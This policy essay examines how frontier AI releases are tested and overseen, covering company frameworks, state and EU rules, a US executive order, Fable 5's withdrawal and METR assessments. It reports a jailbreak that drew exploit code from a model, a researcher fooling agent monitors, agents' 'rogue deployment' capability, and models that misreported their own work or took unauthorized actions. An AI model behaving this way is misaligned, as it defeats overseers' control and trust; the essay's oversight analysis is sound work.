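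OpenAI's April 2025 framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or a designee, who can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. A safety committee of board members who don't manage the company sits above them, and OpenAI said in September 2024 that this committee could delay a release. On paper, that is a stronger check than Anthropic's, but the committee can only act on what people tell it, as was true of NASA's upper managers before the Challenger launch.

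Employees who notice a breach also need a safe way to report it. Anthropic's October 2024 policy let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. That officer also helps decide whether a model is safe enough, so Anthropic promised a way to take complaints about the officer to the board. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to offer an anonymous channel. They must give monthly updates to the employee who files a report and brief their officers and directors every quarter.

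### What the outside rules require

Besides SB 53, the main rules are the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, New York's RAISE Act and a US executive order of June 2026. Members of Congress have put forward three stronger proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

| Rule | Main duty | Who checks | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
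| European code of practice | Evaluate models with enough time and access; at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the law behind the code | Voluntary to sign; fines possible since August 2026 |
| SB 53 (California) | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize risk assessments at release | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
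| RAISE Act (New York) | Publish and follow a framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | A new state office and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Executive order (US) | None; developers may offer the government early access | The National Security Agency decides which models qualify | None | In force, but the detailed framework is secret |
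| Three proposals in Congress | Evaluations, with a government power to block dangerous models | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | A blocked release; one proposal adds liability for harm | None is law |

The European code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed. AEF-1, a standard for external evaluations that miclchen quotes, also suggests at least 20 business days, though only for substantially new systems.

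Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. That may not breach the code, because its figure applies to "most" evaluations and other testers may have had longer. If the Commission found that OpenAI had broken the law, the maximum fine would equal about 11 days of the company's revenue, which could easily outweigh the benefit of launching a few weeks early. But the Commission has had the power to fine these developers for only four months, and a figure that allows exceptions is hard to enforce.

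The code is even vaguer about access. It requires "appropriate" access without defining it, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They propose three levels. For a minor update, evaluators might only send the model prompts and read its answers. For a large gain in capability, evaluators would see some of the model's internal workings and much more information about it. They would get full access, including the ability to train the model further, if its abilities changed dramatically or if the release depended on their results.

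Deeper access has drawbacks. An evaluator who can train the model further might learn how to get around its safeguards, and a leak could help attackers or competitors. Charnock and colleagues think developers can mostly manage these risks with technical controls and confidentiality rules, as companies in other industries do with auditors. Longer evaluations also take up employees' time and can interfere with a release. This is probably the harder problem, because security controls don't reduce the pressure to launch.

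SB 53 affects testing mainly by making a company's own promises enforceable. It does not set a minimum testing time or require external evaluators, though developers must disclose how far outsiders were involved. A developer that promises three weeks of testing and does only one is breaking the law. A $1 million fine is less than an hour's revenue for a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, so such a company may worry more about bad publicity.

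A law that holds companies to their promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect. It gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that the law influenced it, but developers will have this incentive whenever they revise their frameworks. SB 53 partly counters this by requiring developers to publish any significant change, with a justification, within 30 days, but it does not ensure independent approval of the change.

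The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. New York will still get incident reports sooner than California, which usually allows 15 days.

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days. This period ends when the developer shares the model with other "trusted partners," which may be well before the public gets it.

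Twenty business days is about 28 calendar days, so the American and European figures are similar in length, but Europe's is a minimum and America's is a maximum. A developer that gave the government two days would be within the American limit. The American framework also covers a narrower danger. The National Security Agency chooses the models by their cyber capabilities, using classified tests, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would apparently not qualify.

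Officials finalized the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers and who has access to it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the White House then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

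There may be good reasons to keep the hacking tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them. The reasons for keeping the length of testing or the rules for choosing partners secret are less clear. If the government cut its tests from 30 days to five because a company was in a hurry, outsiders wouldn't know that the check had weakened.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, ten days after the order, the government used a much stronger power. It imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using two versions of a model the company had released on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for selected organizations that defend computer systems. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for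 everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the controls were a response to a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter did not explain its concern in any detail.

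Anthropic tested weaker models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit. If Anthropic is right, the report showed a gap in Fable 5's safeguards but not a new danger, though the company had an obvious interest in making the gap look minor. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests from programmers, and such false alarms can eventually lead people to demand a weaker filter.

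The withdrawal shows that the US government can stop a model after its release. Eighteen days under export controls probably cost Anthropic far more than the $1 million California could fine it for one violation. But the controls were not a penalty for rushed testing. Anthropic says that it, the government, AISI and private groups had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The model had failed no published standard, so other developers could not tell how much testing would protect them from the same treatment.

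Anthropic has since proposed a way to score such bypasses, or jailbreaks. The score would depend on how much new ability the user gains, how many kinds of attack the method works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on new ability because weaker models could do the same things. An agreed scale would let the government and developers settle in advance which findings justify a withdrawal. A company under pressure could still argue for a lower score, so someone outside the company should assign it.

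Two weeks after the export controls, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to customers the government had cleared, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). The same day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary program was an involuntary preapproval system. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached a similar conclusion.

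The order rules out mandatory licensing. According to a legal analysis in Just Security, courts would quickly block a licensing system that had no basis in a statute. A company that has just watched its main rival lose two models may still agree to a request it could legally refuse. But a check that depends on such fear could disappear whenever officials lose interest, and outsiders might not notice because no rule would have been repealed.

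### The proposals in Congress

A statute would be harder to drop quietly. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set the clearest limit on releases, since developers would need the regulator's approval to release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model but would not set binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, which could solve much of the problem of evaluators' access.

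According to Transformer, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months. GPT-5 came out only 16 months ago, so Congress would be writing rules for models that nobody has seen yet. A regulator would also need enough experts to run its own evaluations, or it might rely on the developers' employees, as the FAA relied on Boeing's for the 737 MAX. A power to block dangerous models would also depend on the tests used to identify them, and many of those tests are already too easy.

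### The release that OpenAI canceled

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal story *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it more often pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

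The model was also better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI held back a product that customers would probably have wanted. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). This is good evidence that an internal evaluation can stop a release weeks before the launch date, even when a competitor is close behind.

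The circumstances made the decision easier than it might be next time. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra that month, so it already had a new model to sell. A failure in the release candidate would also have been unusually embarrassing. OpenAI had disclosed a series of incidents in which its agents exceeded their instructions, and the week before it had paused training its most advanced models. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

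OpenAI had also accepted a delay in August, when it paused some work on GPT-6 Astra for two weeks. It was the first time the company had paused aspects of AI development over safety, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that days earlier, Anthropic had insisted its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time. Competitive pressure evidently doesn't always prevent delays, but two decisions by one company in two months don't show how it will behave once public attention fades.

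In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the September decision to halt the rollout but said such decisions should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem. This is a real risk for OpenAI's next release. If that model passes because it has learned those particular tests, the tests will have lost some of their value.

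### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they violated its rules on sensitive information. The researchers reject that account and say the company put its own interests ahead of safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

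Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the rules. A company can have good reasons to control what its staff tell an evaluator, especially about security, and an employee who works on safety can still break a confidentiality rule. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could weaken external evaluation, because employees who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. METR relied partly on interviews with staff when it assessed Anthropic's research speed.

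SB 53 would not clearly protect safety employees' conversations with external evaluators. It forbids retaliation against certain safety employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority to deal with it. External evaluators aren't on that list. Lawmakers could add evaluators the developer has invited in, and protect only disclosures about the subject of the evaluation.

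Evaluators have little legal protection. Companies that sign the European code promise to use independent external evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. In the United States, companies still choose whether to give evaluators access, so an evaluator that publishes an embarrassing result has no right to test the next model.

### Assessing a company instead of a model

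METR conducted its first periodic assessment of whole companies in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI agents. METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down.

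This kind of assessment doesn't depend on a launch date, so delays to a model can't shorten it to three days. It also covers models that a company uses internally and may never release. METR had time for work that would not fit into most testing windows. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic and, with modest effort, disabled or fooled the software that monitors the company's agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

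The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But they could redact private information, and any of them could have withdrawn without METR announcing it, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and then left. METR also admits that its need for good relationships affected some of its judgments. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

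The main objection to periodic assessments is that they don't block anything and soon go out of date. METR's assessment period ended on March 16, and by the end of September OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. METR tentatively planned its next assessment for late 2026, although it expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. In summer, a company could still cite a reassuring report from spring while its staff used a far more capable model.

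One remedy would be to make assessments expire. A company might have to stop giving employees new models if its last assessment was more than six months old, much as an airline can't keep flying a plane with a broken part after the repair deadline. The company would then have a reason to help the evaluator finish on time. But the law would have to set the six-month limit, or the company could extend it whenever a model was late.

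### A minimum wait before internal use

Another option is to test a model for a fixed period before employees can use it. Harm can begin before release, as Apollo's Hobbhahn argued, and METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that someone could also steal an unreleased model and calls for evaluations earlier in development. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying a public release without also delaying development and internal use, because the company's staff can then keep using the model to build a stronger one while outsiders know less and less about what the company has.

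A fixed wait would also give managers less reason to hurry testers. If nobody can use the model for 20 business days, finishing the tests in three doesn't let anyone use it sooner. The company would have to restart the wait for each significantly different version. If it trained a new version every week, employees would always be working with one at least four weeks old. Developers would be tempted to call most changes minor, so someone independent would have to check.

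The most serious objection is that waiting doesn't help if the tests can't find the problem. In July 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of a model that could work for long periods without supervision. Monitoring during a limited rollout to employees had revealed unauthorized actions that earlier tests had missed (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*). OpenAI wrote new tests based on those incidents before restoring limited access. Four more weeks with the old tests would probably have taught it much less than the monitored rollout did.

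A wait could therefore end with a small, closely monitored trial instead of immediate access for everyone. The trial would need its own minimum length and a limit on what the model could access. Otherwise, employees with a deadline would start relying on the model during the trial, and stopping it would become as hard as stopping a launch.
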